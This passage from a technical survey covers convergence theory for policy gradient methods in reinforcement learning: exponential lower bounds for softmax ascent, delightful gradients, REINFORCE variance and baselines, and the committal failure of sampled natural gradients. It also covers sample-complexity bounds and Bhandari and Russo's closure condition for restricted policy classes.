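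DeWeese and Qu change the gradient rather than the starting distribution. Their $k$-step gradient holds a sampled deterministic policy fixed for $k$ steps, and its error bounds contain no mismatch coefficient. The guarantee improves exponentially with $k$, but with a discount factor of 600/601 we should expect to need a $k$ of at least several hundred, because holding the policy for fewer steps never reaches the reward.

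### Slow learning with full coverage

The chain might suggest that coverage is the whole problem. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that it isn't. In their theorem training starts from a uniformly random state, the initial policy is uniform, the gradients are exact, and no state has more than three actions. The mismatch coefficient is at most the number of states $n_S$. Even so, for every discount factor above 0.96 and every large enough $n_S$, there is a problem on which softmax gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ needs at least

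$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,n_S^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average gap over states down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears in an exponent of an exponent. The theorem holds for step sizes below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$, a range that includes those in the known convergence proofs for this method.

The problem is again a kind of chain. Its main states have numbers from 1 to $H$, with $H$ proportional to the effective horizon, and each has a companion state. In a main state $s\ge3$, the agent can

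- exit for good with a reward of about ½;
- gamble, which pays slightly less than exiting and then usually ends the episode, but with a small probability leads to the companion of state $s-2$;
- continue, which pays nothing and leads to the companion of state $s-1$.

In a companion state, the agent either exits with a reward of about ½ or moves on to the corresponding main state. In states 1 and 2, it chooses between a reward close to 1 and a reward close to −1, and the episode then ends. Rewards range from −1 to 1. Under the best policy, the agent continues at every opportunity until it reaches state 2, where it collects the reward close to 1.

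Continuing is better only if the policy acts well further down the chain. Under the initial uniform policy, the choice in states 1 and 2 has an average value of zero, so continuing is worth less than taking ½ now. To prolong this, Li and colleagues make states 1 and 2 large groups of identical copies. Each copy gets a share of visits of order $1/n_S$, so the policy there takes about $n_S/\eta$ steps to improve. Meanwhile, "booster" states send extra visits to the other main states, where the policy quickly learns not to continue.

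### Where the power of 1.5 comes from

In this construction, the learning time of each main state is at least about the 1.5th power of the learning time of the state two places earlier. We can recover the exponent from the three softmax scores if we ignore constants, the step size and powers of $1-\gamma$.

Let $T$ be the time that the policy in state $s-2$ takes to improve. Until then, continuing has a negative advantage in state $s$, so its score falls. The fall slows as the action becomes rarer, because the derivative has the action's probability as a factor, and the score ends up near $-\tfrac12\log T$. The rewards are set so that gambling becomes better than exiting exactly when the policy in state $s-2$ has improved. Probability then moves from exiting to gambling, until the score for exiting is almost as low as the score for continuing.

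Softmax gradient steps never change the sum of the scores in a state, which started at zero. With two scores near $-\tfrac12\log T$, the score for gambling must be near $\log T$. The probability of continuing is then about

$$\frac{e^{-\frac12\log T}}{e^{\log T}}=T^{-3/2}.$$

Continuing is now the best action. But the time softmax ascent takes to recover an action is inversely proportional to the action's probability, as in the two-action bandit, so the policy in state $s$ needs about $T^{3/2}$ steps to recover. Without the gamble, the scores of exiting and continuing would be $\pm\tfrac12\log T$, the probability of continuing would be $1/T$, and recovery would take only order $T$ steps.

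If state 1 takes a million steps, this rule gives a billion for state 3, about $3\times10^{13}$ for state 5 and $2\times10^{20}$ for state 7. Mei and colleagues' upper bound still holds, because its constant $c$ is the smallest probability that an optimal action has at any point during training, and here that probability falls close to zero after starting at ⅓ or more.

The main states are too few to affect an average over all states. The final version of the problem therefore also gives the agent a choice in the booster states between taking a quick reward and moving on. Booster states make up more than a third of all states, and over 90% of them stay more than 0.22 below their optimal value, which is enough for an average gap of 0.07.

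Li and colleagues give no explicit minimum for $n_S$ and say that the constants are uninformative. Combining the constants in the proof gives a minimum of more than $10^{46}$ states, even at a discount factor of 0.96. The theorem therefore describes how the method scales in the worst case, and it can't be used to predict a running time for any problem that fits on a computer. The mechanism is more worrying than the formula, because an action that helps only after other parts of the policy have improved can become very unlikely before then. Huang and colleagues found a related collapse with a single prompt and a fixed list of responses.

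### Natural gradients, penalties and other parameterisations

The natural policy gradient is fast on Li and colleagues' problem. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its general bound at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 570,000 iterations, however many states there are. Li and colleagues see this as support for TRPO and PPO, two popular algorithms related to the natural gradient, though the bound doesn't apply to either.

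Regularisation helps if it is strong enough. The log barrier, for instance, makes the bound for softmax ascent polynomial. Agarwal and colleagues and Li and colleagues both left open whether the more common entropy bonus does the same, and *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* reports that there was still no polynomial guarantee for it in 2026. The linear rate that Mei and colleagues proved doesn't settle that question, because a linear rate can have an exponentially small constant. The explicit bound that *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* derives for the softmax with an entropy bonus is exponential in at least one parameter of the problem.

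Its own replacement for the softmax, with a matching penalty, uses a power function from the Tsallis family of divergences. When two actions' scores differ by 20, the softmax gives the worse one a probability of about two in a billion, while the Tsallis version with exponent parameter ½ gives it about 0.4%. Because low-scoring actions keep more probability, the bound becomes polynomial, even for the original objective without the penalty. The theorem still assumes that training can start in every state, so it would not help on the chain of Agarwal and colleagues.

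### Delightful gradients

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) keeps the softmax but changes the update. A "corner" is a policy that almost always picks one action. Near a bad corner, actions worse than the dominant one lower the average reward, which gives the dominant action a positive advantage. Since that action also has nearly all the probability, its score can rise faster than the best action's.

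In a bandit with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that chooses the actions with probabilities 0.02, 0.94 and 0.04 has an average reward of 0.87. The first two actions therefore have positive advantages, 0.13 and 0.03. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives rates of increase of 0.0026 and 0.0282, so the second-best action gains almost eleven times as fast as the best one.

The delightful policy gradient multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on what Mei and Osband call delight, which is the advantage times the negative logarithm of the action's probability. Rare actions with negative advantages get weights close to zero. In the limiting case, called the "enlightened gradient", the update drops every action with a negative advantage. For the same bandit and policy, the best action's score rises at a rate of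 0.0020 under this update, and the second-best action's score falls at 0.0008.

They prove that the time to escape is at most

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(1)}$$

for $K$ actions, where $\pi_0(j)$ and $\pi_0(1)$ are the starting probabilities of the dominant and the best action, $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards and $\varepsilon_0=1-\pi_0(j)$. More exactly, by this time either the best action has caught up or the policy has left the region where the analysis applies. Mei and Osband describe the bound as logarithmic in the ratio of the probabilities, and an exponential improvement. I think that oversells it. The region requires $\pi_0(1)\ge\varepsilon_0/K$, so a policy in it with a very small $\pi_0(1)$ has an equally small $\varepsilon_0$, and the bound grows at least as fast as $1/\pi_0(1)$.

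With only two actions, there is no third action to reinforce the dominant one, and the new update is no faster. Starting from a probability of 0.001, the enlightened gradient takes 511 units of time to bring the better action to ½, compared with 506 for the ordinary gradient. Delightful gradients remove updates in the wrong direction, but the better action's small probability still slows updates in the right direction.

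The experiments do show a large benefit where there are bad actions to ignore. With rewards of 1, $1-\Delta$ and 0, as $\Delta$ shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, the ordinary gradient's escape time grew faster than $1/\Delta$, while the delightful gradient's grew roughly in proportion to $1/\Delta$. In another test, Mei and Osband trained a small neural network to give the same wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, then trained it on reward for correct answers. Longer bad training left the ordinary gradient with more errors after 10,000 steps, but hardly changed the delightful gradient's error rate.

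For problems with several states, they prove convergence to the optimal policy at an eventual rate of $1/t$. The theorem assumes a minimum share of visits for every state, so it does not address exploration. It also analyses a different update, closer to a natural gradient with the negative advantages removed, which adds each positive advantage directly to the action's score without multiplying by the action's probability. The theorem gives no explicit convergence time for the chain of Li and colleagues, which is difficult for a different reason than a bandit. The best action in a bandit always has a positive advantage, but the optimal action in that chain has a negative one for most of the run, so the new weights would suppress it along with the bad actions.

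Shared parameters can make the enlightened gradient worse than the ordinary one. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, an action earns 10 in one state and −100 in another, the two states are equally likely, and a single parameter sets the action's probability $p$ in both. The ordinary gradient converges to the best choice, $p=0$. The enlightened gradient gives too little weight to the large loss and converges to $p=1/11$, with an average reward of about −4.

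### Does training have to start everywhere?

The convergence theorem for the tabular softmax assumes a positive starting probability in every state. Whether the theorem needs this assumption still seems to be an open question in its most interesting form.

The counterexample of Mei and colleagues only partly settles whether convergence requires full coverage. It consists of separate bandits, one per state, and the agent never moves between them. If training never starts in a particular state, the policy there never changes. But no policy can reach that state from the others, so the failure doesn't reduce the value that training is maximising. It matters only when we evaluate the policy from a starting distribution that includes that state. Mei and colleagues left open the case of unichain problems, in which every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. *On the Linear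 Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization* (2023) still listed convergence without full coverage as an open problem, and the 2026 theorems in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* and by Mei and Osband assume coverage.

The exact traps found so far rely on probabilities of exactly zero, which softmax policies never produce, so the traps don't apply to them. In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, training starts only on the left, and a softmax policy initially chooses right 1% of the time in both states. Crossing from the left has a negative advantage at first, so its probability falls, and after a long time $t$ it is roughly proportional to $1/t$. Visits to the right state become rarer at the same rate, but the sum of $1/t$ over time is infinite, so the policy in that state never stops improving. Once its probability of staying there passes 0.70, crossing has a positive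 advantage, and the probability of crossing from the left starts to rise.

Integrating the equations of motion puts that moment more than $10^{80}$ units of time after the start. Softmax ascent does converge to the optimum here, but too slowly to be of practical use. A counterexample to convergence would need a state whose visit frequency decays faster than $1/t$, so that total learning there stays finite.

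## Convergence proofs when the gradient is estimated from samples

An agent that learns from its own trajectories gets no information about actions it has stopped trying. This problem doesn't arise with exact gradients, and it changes which algorithm is preferable. The natural policy gradient converges much faster than the ordinary gradient when both are exact. When it learns from samples, however, it can settle permanently on a suboptimal action, which the ordinary gradient with a softmax policy cannot do, at least in bandits.

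### The REINFORCE estimator

REINFORCE plays an episode and then makes the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the rewards that followed them. Its refined version for decision processes, GPOMDP, estimates the gradient from one trajectory as

$$\hat g=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r_h\sum_{l=0}^{h}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l|s_l),$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and $H$ is the length of the episode. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so each reward is paired only with the actions up to that point. To account for discounting, the agent ends the episode after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. It then reaches step $h$ with probability $\gamma^h$, and the estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many trajectories is the exact gradient.

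A single estimate can still be far from the average. Take a bandit with two arms that always give rewards of 1 and 0.8, and a softmax policy that starts by choosing each with probability ½. The exact derivative with respect to the better arm's score is 0.05. The estimate is 0.5 if the agent draws the better arm and −0.4 if it draws the worse one. These estimates average to 0.05, but their standard deviation is 0.45, nine times the exact derivative. The agent would have to average 81 draws to get an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.05.

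Most of this noise arises because both rewards are positive, so whichever arm the agent draws becomes more likely. Subtracting a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the action, leaves the average estimate unchanged. With the policy's value of 0.9 as the baseline, drawing the better arm gives $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. Drawing the worse arm also gives 0.05, because its below-average reward lowers its own score. The noise disappears here only because the two arms start out equally likely. If the better arm has probability 0.1, the two possible estimates are 0.162 and 0.002, with an average of 0.018.

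Longer episodes give noisier gradient estimates because each reward multiplies a sum over many earlier actions. Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, bound the variance by a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, a factor that equals a million when $\gamma=0.99$. The baseline also has to be estimated, and subtracting an estimate doesn't always help. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 work on almost locally optimal policies, subtracting an estimated state value improved the results for a pendulum controller, but using a one-step estimate of the advantage made them worse.

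### Why unbiased estimates are not enough

Suppose we know only that the estimates are unbiased and have bounded variance. For a softmax bandit with rewards between −1 and 1, a step of size $\eta$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}]-V_t\;\ge\;\eta\,\|\nabla V_t\|^2-\tfrac52\,\eta^2 .$$

The first term is progress and the second is noise. In the two-armed example, the bound guarantees an improvement at the uniform policy only if $\eta$ is below 0.002. If the better arm's probability is 0.001, $\eta$ must be below $3 \times 10^{-8}$. With a fixed step size, the bound therefore does not guarantee improvement where the gradient is small, whether the policy is good or bad.

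The standard remedy is to shrink the step size like $1/\sqrt t$. The smallest expected squared gradient norm in $T$ steps is then of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor, so finding a gradient of norm $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ trajectories. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) credits Yuan, Gower and Lazaric with working out the details for REINFORCE as late as 2022. But, as with exact gradients, a policy with a small gradient can still be far from optimal.

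Zhang and colleagues obtained unbiased estimates with two random stopping times. The first determines which state and action they sample, so that each appears with the right discounted frequency, and the second sets how long they collect rewards from there. In the second phase, they continue the episode with probability $\sqrt\gamma$ at each step and discount rewards by $\sqrt\gamma$ per step. The two factors multiply to $\gamma$, so the estimate is correct on average, and the remaining discount keeps every estimate bounded.

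They also use the noise to escape saddle points. The exact gradient is zero at a saddle point, but a sampled gradient still has a random component along the direction in which the value rises, and an occasional large step amplifies it. Their theorem requires rewards that are all positive or all negative because this keeps the action values, and therefore the noise, away from zero. Up to a logarithmic factor, the method needs at most on the order of $\epsilon^{-9}$ steps to reach a point where the gradient is at most $\epsilon$ and the remaining upward curvature is at most of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. If every saddle has a direction of strictly positive curvature, such points are approximately local optima. In the pendulum experiment, the method achieved higher returns with the occasional large steps than without them. These results don't help a softmax bandit near a bad arm, where the problem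 is a plateau rather than a saddle.

### Fast methods that commit to the wrong arm

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compared the same algorithms with exact and with sampled gradients. In a bandit with exact gradients, the natural policy gradient adds $\eta r(a)$ to the score of every arm $a$, and the gap to the optimum shrinks exponentially. With samples, the agent sees the reward of one arm per step. An unbiased estimate of the whole reward vector divides the observed reward by the probability of drawing that arm and puts zero for every other arm. The update is then

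$$\theta(a_t)\leftarrow\theta(a_t)+\eta\,\frac{r(a_t)}{\pi_t(a_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the arm drawn, and the other scores don't change.

In the example with arms that pay 1 and 0.8, let $\eta=1$. With probability ½ the first draw is the worse arm, and its score rises by $0.8/0.5=1.6$. This raises its probability to 0.832. If the agent draws it again, the probability rises to 0.928, then to 0.968, and so on. The chance that the agent never tries the better arm is

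$$0.5\times0.832\times0.928\times0.968\times\dots\approx0.36.$$

In more than a third of runs, the agent plays only the worse arm, forever. By the same calculation, it plays only the better arm in about 41% of runs. So in more than three quarters of runs, the agent never switches from the first arm it plays, although the rewards are noiseless and playing each arm once would show which is better.

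The update is still unbiased. On average, each step raises the better arm's score by 0.2 relative to the worse arm's. But this average depends on increasingly rare and large corrections. After four draws of the worse arm, the better arm has a probability of 0.014, and drawing it would raise its score by 71. Most runs that reach this point never draw the better arm. A smaller step size makes this failure rarer but doesn't eliminate it. At $\eta=0.1$, the chance of never trying the better arm is about one in 1,800.

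Mei and colleagues compare algorithms by their committal rate, which measures how fast the combined probability of the other arms shrinks when the agent draws the same arm at every step. If this probability shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$, the committal rate is $\alpha$. The chance of never drawing another arm is then a product of factors $1-1/t^\alpha$, up to constants. This infinite product is positive exactly when the sum of $1/t^\alpha$ is finite, which requires $\alpha>1$. A method with a committal rate above 1 for some suboptimal arm therefore fails with positive probability. The natural gradient's rate is infinite because the other arms' probability shrinks exponentially.

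For the plain softmax gradient the rate is exactly 1. Drawing the worse arm raises its score by $\eta$ times its reward times the *other* arm's probability, so the steps get smaller as the policy becomes more certain. Small probabilities make softmax ascent slow with exact gradients, but here they keep the agent from drawing only the worse arm forever. In the example with $\eta=1$, the chance that it has drawn only the worse arm is about 13% after 10 draws and 0.7% after 1,000, and it tends to zero.

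Mei and colleagues prove that a method can't both converge to the best arm with probability 1 and have a positive chance of converging to some arm faster than $1/t$. The theorem applies to methods with the same committal rate for the best arm and at least one other, and it requires that no sequence of draws gives the best arm a higher probability than drawing it every time. Using a fixed number of draws per update doesn't remove the natural gradient's failure.

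A baseline can make the natural gradient converge to the best arm, for a reason that has little to do with variance. Suppose we subtract 0.9 from each reward in the example while keeping the estimate unbiased. Drawing the better arm then makes it more likely to be drawn again, and drawing the worse arm makes it less likely. The natural gradient now converges to the best arm with probability 1, and exponentially fast, even though its variance is still unbounded. But the baseline must lie between the best and second-best rewards, and knowing such a number would already give an agent most of the information it needs. If the baseline is above both rewards, every arm becomes less likely when drawn, and the policy never settles.

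The paper suggests that this theory explains why popular algorithms related to the natural gradient, such as TRPO and PPO, depend so much on the random seed, and why practitioners run several seeds and keep the best. Running several seeds does help in the example, where the chance that ten independent runs all miss the better arm is about one in 24,000. The explanation is plausible for TRPO and PPO, but neither algorithm uses the one-draw update above, and the theorems don't cover their learned value estimates or their limits on how far the policy moves.

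### Why the softmax gradient recovers

An agent that doesn't get stuck on one wrong arm may still fail to find the best one, since it could alternate between two bad arms. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by proving that the probability of choosing the best arm tends to 1 almost surely (with probability 1), even with noisy rewards and a constant step size.

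They first observe that the noise, which the earlier bound treated as constant, vanishes on its own. Suppose the policy draws one of two arms with probability $p$, close to zero. Almost every draw is the common arm and moves the scores by an amount of order $p$. A draw of the rare arm moves them by an amount of order 1, but happens only with probability $p$. The expected squared length of the estimate is therefore of order $p$, as is the length of the exact gradient. The curvature of the objective is at most three times the gradient's length, so the noise term is of order $\eta^2p^2$, while progress is of order $\eta p^2$. With a small enough constant $\eta$, progress exceeds the noise term everywhere.

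For $K$ arms with rewards between −1 and 1, and a smallest difference $\Delta$ between any two arms, they use $\eta=\Delta^2/(40K^{3/2})$ and prove

$$\mathbb{E}[V^*-V_t]\;\le\;\frac{80\,K^{3/2}}{\Delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]}\cdot\frac1t,$$

where $c$ is the smallest probability that the best arm has during the run. This is the same troublesome quantity as in the exact-gradient bound, except that it is now random. In the two-armed example, $c$ is at most ½, so the bound doesn't fall below the initial gap of 0.1 until at least 226,000 draws. The slowness isn't only in the proof, either. The paper gives a problem in which the policy keeps losing at least 90% of the difference between the two best arms for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability.

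Their experiments with ten arms show such plateaus when the best arm's initial probability is 0.02 or 0.03. Surprisingly, using the average past reward as a baseline made performance worse there. The agent had mostly drawn a suboptimal arm, so the baseline was close to that arm's reward. A rare draw of the best arm therefore raised its score much less than it would have without a baseline.

### Any step size converges, but not all are safe

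The step size in that theorem depends on $\Delta$, which is unknown. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that softmax gradient ascent converges to the best arm almost surely with *any* constant step size. Large steps can lower the expected reward, so the proof relies on the number of times each arm is drawn rather than on steady improvement.

The agent draws at least two arms infinitely often. Suppose instead that it draws only one arm from some point on. It then draws each other arm only finitely often, so that arm's probabilities over time have a finite sum and its score stays bounded. The steps in the remaining arm's score are proportional to the other arms' combined probability, which also has a finite sum, so its score stays bounded too. But if all the scores are bounded, every arm's probability stays above some positive number and the agent draws every arm infinitely often, which contradicts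 the assumption.

Of the arms drawn infinitely often, the worst eventually has a lower average reward than the policy, so its score drifts down. If the best arm were drawn only finitely often, its score would be bounded, and the worst arm's probability could exceed the best arm's by at most a constant factor. This contradicts the agent drawing the worst arm infinitely often and the best arm only finitely often. The best arm must therefore be drawn infinitely often, and the same argument then eliminates the others one at a time, from the worst upwards. Like the 2023 proof, this one assumes that no two arms have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to scores that are linear in given features, under conditions on the features.

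Convergence is almost sure, and the average gap over $T$ steps eventually falls like $\log T/T$, but the theorem does not bound how long it takes to reach that rate. The experiment in *Small steps no more* uses four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, for which the 2023 theorem would require a step size of about 0.00007. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. With a step size of 100, one run in ten was still far from the optimum after a million steps, and with 1,000, three were. Over a million steps, then, a method that is certain to converge had a failure rate close to that of the natural gradient in the two-armed example.

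Regret, the total reward lost while learning, distinguishes these cases. At best, it grows logarithmically with the number of steps. According to *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), work from 2025 showed that logarithmic regret can fail once the step size exceeds the difference between the two best arms. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) bounds the regret over $n$ steps by a multiple of $\log n/\eta$, but requires the step size $\eta$ to be at most of order $\Delta_{\min}^2/(\Delta_{\max}\log n)$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest differences from the best arm. Even with the largest allowed step size, the bound grows like $\log^2 n$, slightly faster than the best possible rate. A lower bound for the continuous-time version suggests that the square of $\Delta_{\min}$ is unavoidable.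 *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes the conditions on the step size and finds a threshold that scales like one over the number of arms, as earlier work had conjectured. An agent still can't choose a safe step size without knowing roughly how much the arms' expected rewards differ.

### How many trajectories a good policy takes

For general decision processes, most sample bounds assume gradient domination in a weak form:

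$$J^*-J(\theta)\;\le\;\chi\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|+\psi .$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $J^*$ is its maximum within the policy class, and $\chi$ and $\psi$ are constants. The assumption allows suboptimal stationary points, but their expected reward is at most $\psi$ below $J^*$. Yuan, Gower and Lazaric showed in 2022 that, under this assumption and a bound on the variance of the gradient estimates, REINFORCE gets within $\psi+\epsilon$ of $J^*$ with about $\epsilon^{-3}$ trajectories.

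The exponent follows from balancing progress against noise. When the gap above $\psi$ is $\epsilon$, the gradient norm is at least $\epsilon/\chi$, so a step gains about $\eta\epsilon^2$ and loses about $\eta^2$ to noise, ignoring constants. The gain exceeds the loss only if $\eta$ is at most of order $\epsilon^2$. Closing a gap of $\epsilon$ at a rate of $\eta\epsilon^2$ per step takes about $1/(\eta\epsilon)$ steps, which is of order $\epsilon^{-3}$ for the largest such $\eta$.

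With less noise, the agent could take larger steps. Variance-reduced methods keep a running estimate of the gradient and update it with the difference between the gradients at the new and old policies, both computed from the same trajectories. If the policies are close, most of the noise cancels. But each trajectory comes from only one policy, so the other gradient needs an importance weight, the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. The variance of these weights can be infinite, though earlier proofs assumed it was finite. Paczolay and colleagues show this in a one-step problem with normally distributed actions, where the variance becomes infinite once the new policy's standard deviation reaches $\sqrt2$ times the old one's.

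Their remedy, defensive importance sampling, draws each trajectory at random from one of the two policies and computes its weight relative to the mixture. With an even mixture, no weight can exceed 2. Paczolay and colleagues used this to find nearly stationary points with on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ trajectories instead of $\epsilon^{-4}$. Cesani and colleagues also assumed gradient domination and needed on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, to reduce the gap in value to $\epsilon$. Their step size was of order $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$. Their comparison of methods, all under some form of gradient domination, follows.

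| Method | Trajectories | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (GPOMDP) | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | A condition on the second derivatives of the log-policy |
| STORM-PG, earlier analysis | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | The same, and bounded variance of importance weights |
| N-PG-IGT, which avoids importance weights | $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ | The condition for REINFORCE, and additional second-order smoothness |
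| HARPG | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | The same, and products with the matrix of second derivatives |
| ANPG, a natural gradient method | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | Second-order conditions and Fisher information |
| LVR-PG, which includes a defensive STORM-PG | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | None of these |

They also prove that no algorithm can do better than $\epsilon^{-2}$ in the worst case, even when gradient domination holds with $\psi=0$. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$, and by the factor $\chi^3$ in the upper bound.

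This lower bound is consistent with the $1/t$ rate for bandits, under which only about $1/\epsilon$ draws suffice. The bandit rate is for a fixed problem, with a constant proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, whereas the lower bound allows a harder problem as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If the arms differ by only about $\epsilon$, the bandit bound becomes $\epsilon^{-3}$, the same as for REINFORCE under gradient domination.

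### Problems with many states

The almost-sure theorems for the softmax gradient cover only bandits, and both papers leave the extension to several states open. The sample bounds cover many states but assume a fixed $\chi$, which the tabular softmax lacks because its gradient can be arbitrarily small at a bad policy. One way to obtain a fixed $\chi$ is to require that the Fisher information matrix be bounded away from singular, a common assumption for neural policies. Another is to change the algorithm. Mei and colleagues list two results from 2021 that reach $\epsilon^{-2}$ for softmax policies, one by adding an entropy bonus and the other by truncating the gradients.

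The natural gradient can also work with samples if its action values are accurate enough. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum with high probability when it uses estimated action values and training can start in every state. The one-draw update fails because it has no usable estimate for an arm it has stopped drawing.

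Sampling makes the exploration problem worse when training can't start in every state. On the chain of Agarwal and colleagues, the only reward is at the far end, so until the agent first collects it, every REINFORCE estimate without a baseline is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change. Gradient domination with $\psi=0$ does hold for some finite $\chi$ at any particular policy on this chain, but with 600 steps, a gap of 75 and a gradient below $10^{-71}$ mean that $\chi$ must exceed $10^{72}$. A sample bound proportional to $\chi^3/\epsilon^2$ would then exceed $10^{216}$ trajectories, even for $\epsilon=1$.

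## Restricted policy classes: when every stationary point is optimal

Using a separate parameter for every state-action pair is practical only in small problems. A warehouse with 20 products and 100 possible stock levels for each has $10^{40}$ states, and a robot arm has infinitely many. Such problems require a restricted policy class, but the two-state trap shows that containing an optimal policy does not guarantee that every stationary point in the class is optimal. Bhandari and Russo found a stronger condition that does, and several textbook control problems satisfy it with very small classes.

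### The one-step problem

As in the two-state example, we minimise costs. Let $C(\theta)$ be the expected discounted cost of the policy $\pi_\theta$, $J_\theta(s)$ its cost from state $s$, and $\lambda_\theta(s)$ its expected discounted visits to $s$. $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ once and following $\pi_\theta$ afterwards. The one-step objective is

$$\ell_\theta(\bar\theta)=\sum_s\lambda_\theta(s)\,Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\bar\theta}),$$

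where $Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\bar\theta})$ averages $Q_\theta(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi_{\bar\theta}$. It measures the cost of using $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ for a single step, in the states that $\pi_\theta$ visits, before going back to $\pi_\theta$. Policy iteration minimises this objective over all policies in each round. The problem is far easier than minimising $C$ because the visits and the future costs stay fixed while $\bar\theta$ varies. If the parameters are action probabilities, the one-step objective is linear.

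At the current policy, the two objectives have the same gradient. To see why, write the performance difference lemma for costs:

$$C(\bar\theta)-C(\theta)=\sum_s\lambda_{\bar\theta}(s)\big[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\bar\theta})-J_\theta(s)\big].$$

Moving $\bar\theta$ away from $\theta$ changes both the visits and the bracketed terms. But every bracketed term is zero at $\bar\theta=\theta$, so the change in visits has no first-order effect, and only the gradient of $\ell_\theta$ remains. This form of the policy gradient theorem contains no $\log\pi_\theta$, so it also covers deterministic policies such as "accept any offer above $\theta$".

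Bhandari and Russo's main theorem has two central conditions:

- The class is closed under policy improvement. For every policy in the class, the class also contains a greedy reply, which takes an action with the lowest $Q_\theta(s,a)$ in every state.
- For every $\theta$, the one-step objective $\ell_\theta$ has no suboptimal stationary points within the class.

If $C$ is also differentiable and the starting distribution $\mu$ covers the states that an optimal policy visits, then every stationary point of $C$ is optimal among all policies, including those outside the class.

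### Why the theorem holds

Let $\theta$ be a stationary point of $C$. Since the gradients agree, $\theta$ is also a stationary point of $\ell_\theta$. By the second condition, it minimises $\ell_\theta$, so no policy in the class gives a one-step improvement over $\pi_\theta$.

Closure extends this from the class to all policies. The class contains a greedy reply, and no policy whatsoever can do better than that in the one-step problem. Define the one-step gain in state $s$ as

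$$\Delta_\theta(s)=J_\theta(s)-\min_aQ_\theta(s,a),$$

which is never negative. The current policy does as well as the greedy reply, so $\sum_s\lambda_\theta(s)\Delta_\theta(s)=0$, and each term must be zero. The first step of each episode alone contributes $\mu(s)$ to the visits, so the gain is zero in every state where training can start.

Now compare $\pi_\theta$ with an optimal policy $\pi^*$, which makes $\lambda^*(s)$ visits to each state. By the performance difference lemma,

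$$C(\theta)-C^*=\sum_s\lambda^*(s)\big[J_\theta(s)-Q_\theta(s,\pi^*)\big]\le\sum_s\lambda^*(s)\,\Delta_\theta(s)=0.$$

The last sum is zero because $\mu$ covers every state that $\pi^*$ visits. So $\pi_\theta$ is optimal.

Unlike the hidden convexity argument, this proof doesn't require the class's occupancy measures to form a convex set, or the policies to determine their parameters. But the theorem applies only when a stationary point exists, so, as Bhandari and Russo acknowledge, it isn't useful for the unregularised softmax, whose optimum lies at infinity.

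### The closure test in the two-state example

In the version with $\gamma=0.8$, the always-left policy makes 4.6 discounted visits to the left state and 0.4 to the right. The one-step objective for a reply that goes right with probability $t$ in both states is

$$4.6\,(5+1.8t)+0.4\,(6-1.2t)=25.4+7.8t.$$

This is a straight line, as it is for every other policy in the class, so the second condition holds. Closure fails because the greedy policy with respect to always-left is stay-put, which lowers the objective to 24.92 but lies outside the class. Within the class, always-left itself minimises the objective, at 25.4. This gap of 0.48 is enough to create a stationary point whose cost is 4.2 above the optimum.

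In a finite problem, a closed class always contains an optimal policy, because policy iteration can start in the class and stay there. The example shows that a class can contain an optimal policy without being closed.

### From one step to a convergence rate

If the one-step problem satisfies gradient domination, the full problem inherits it. The proof needs a constant that relates a policy's one-step gains to its total shortfall. Bhandari and Russo define $\kappa$ as the smallest number for which

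$$\sum_s\mu(s)\big[J_\theta(s)-J^*(s)\big]\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\mu(s)\,\Delta_\theta(s)$$

holds for every policy in the class. The left side is $C(\theta)-C^*$. Replacing $\mu$ by the larger $\lambda_\theta$ on the right, and using closure again, we get

$$C(\theta)-C^*\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\Big[\ell_\theta(\theta)-\min_{\bar\theta}\ell_\theta(\bar\theta)\Big].$$

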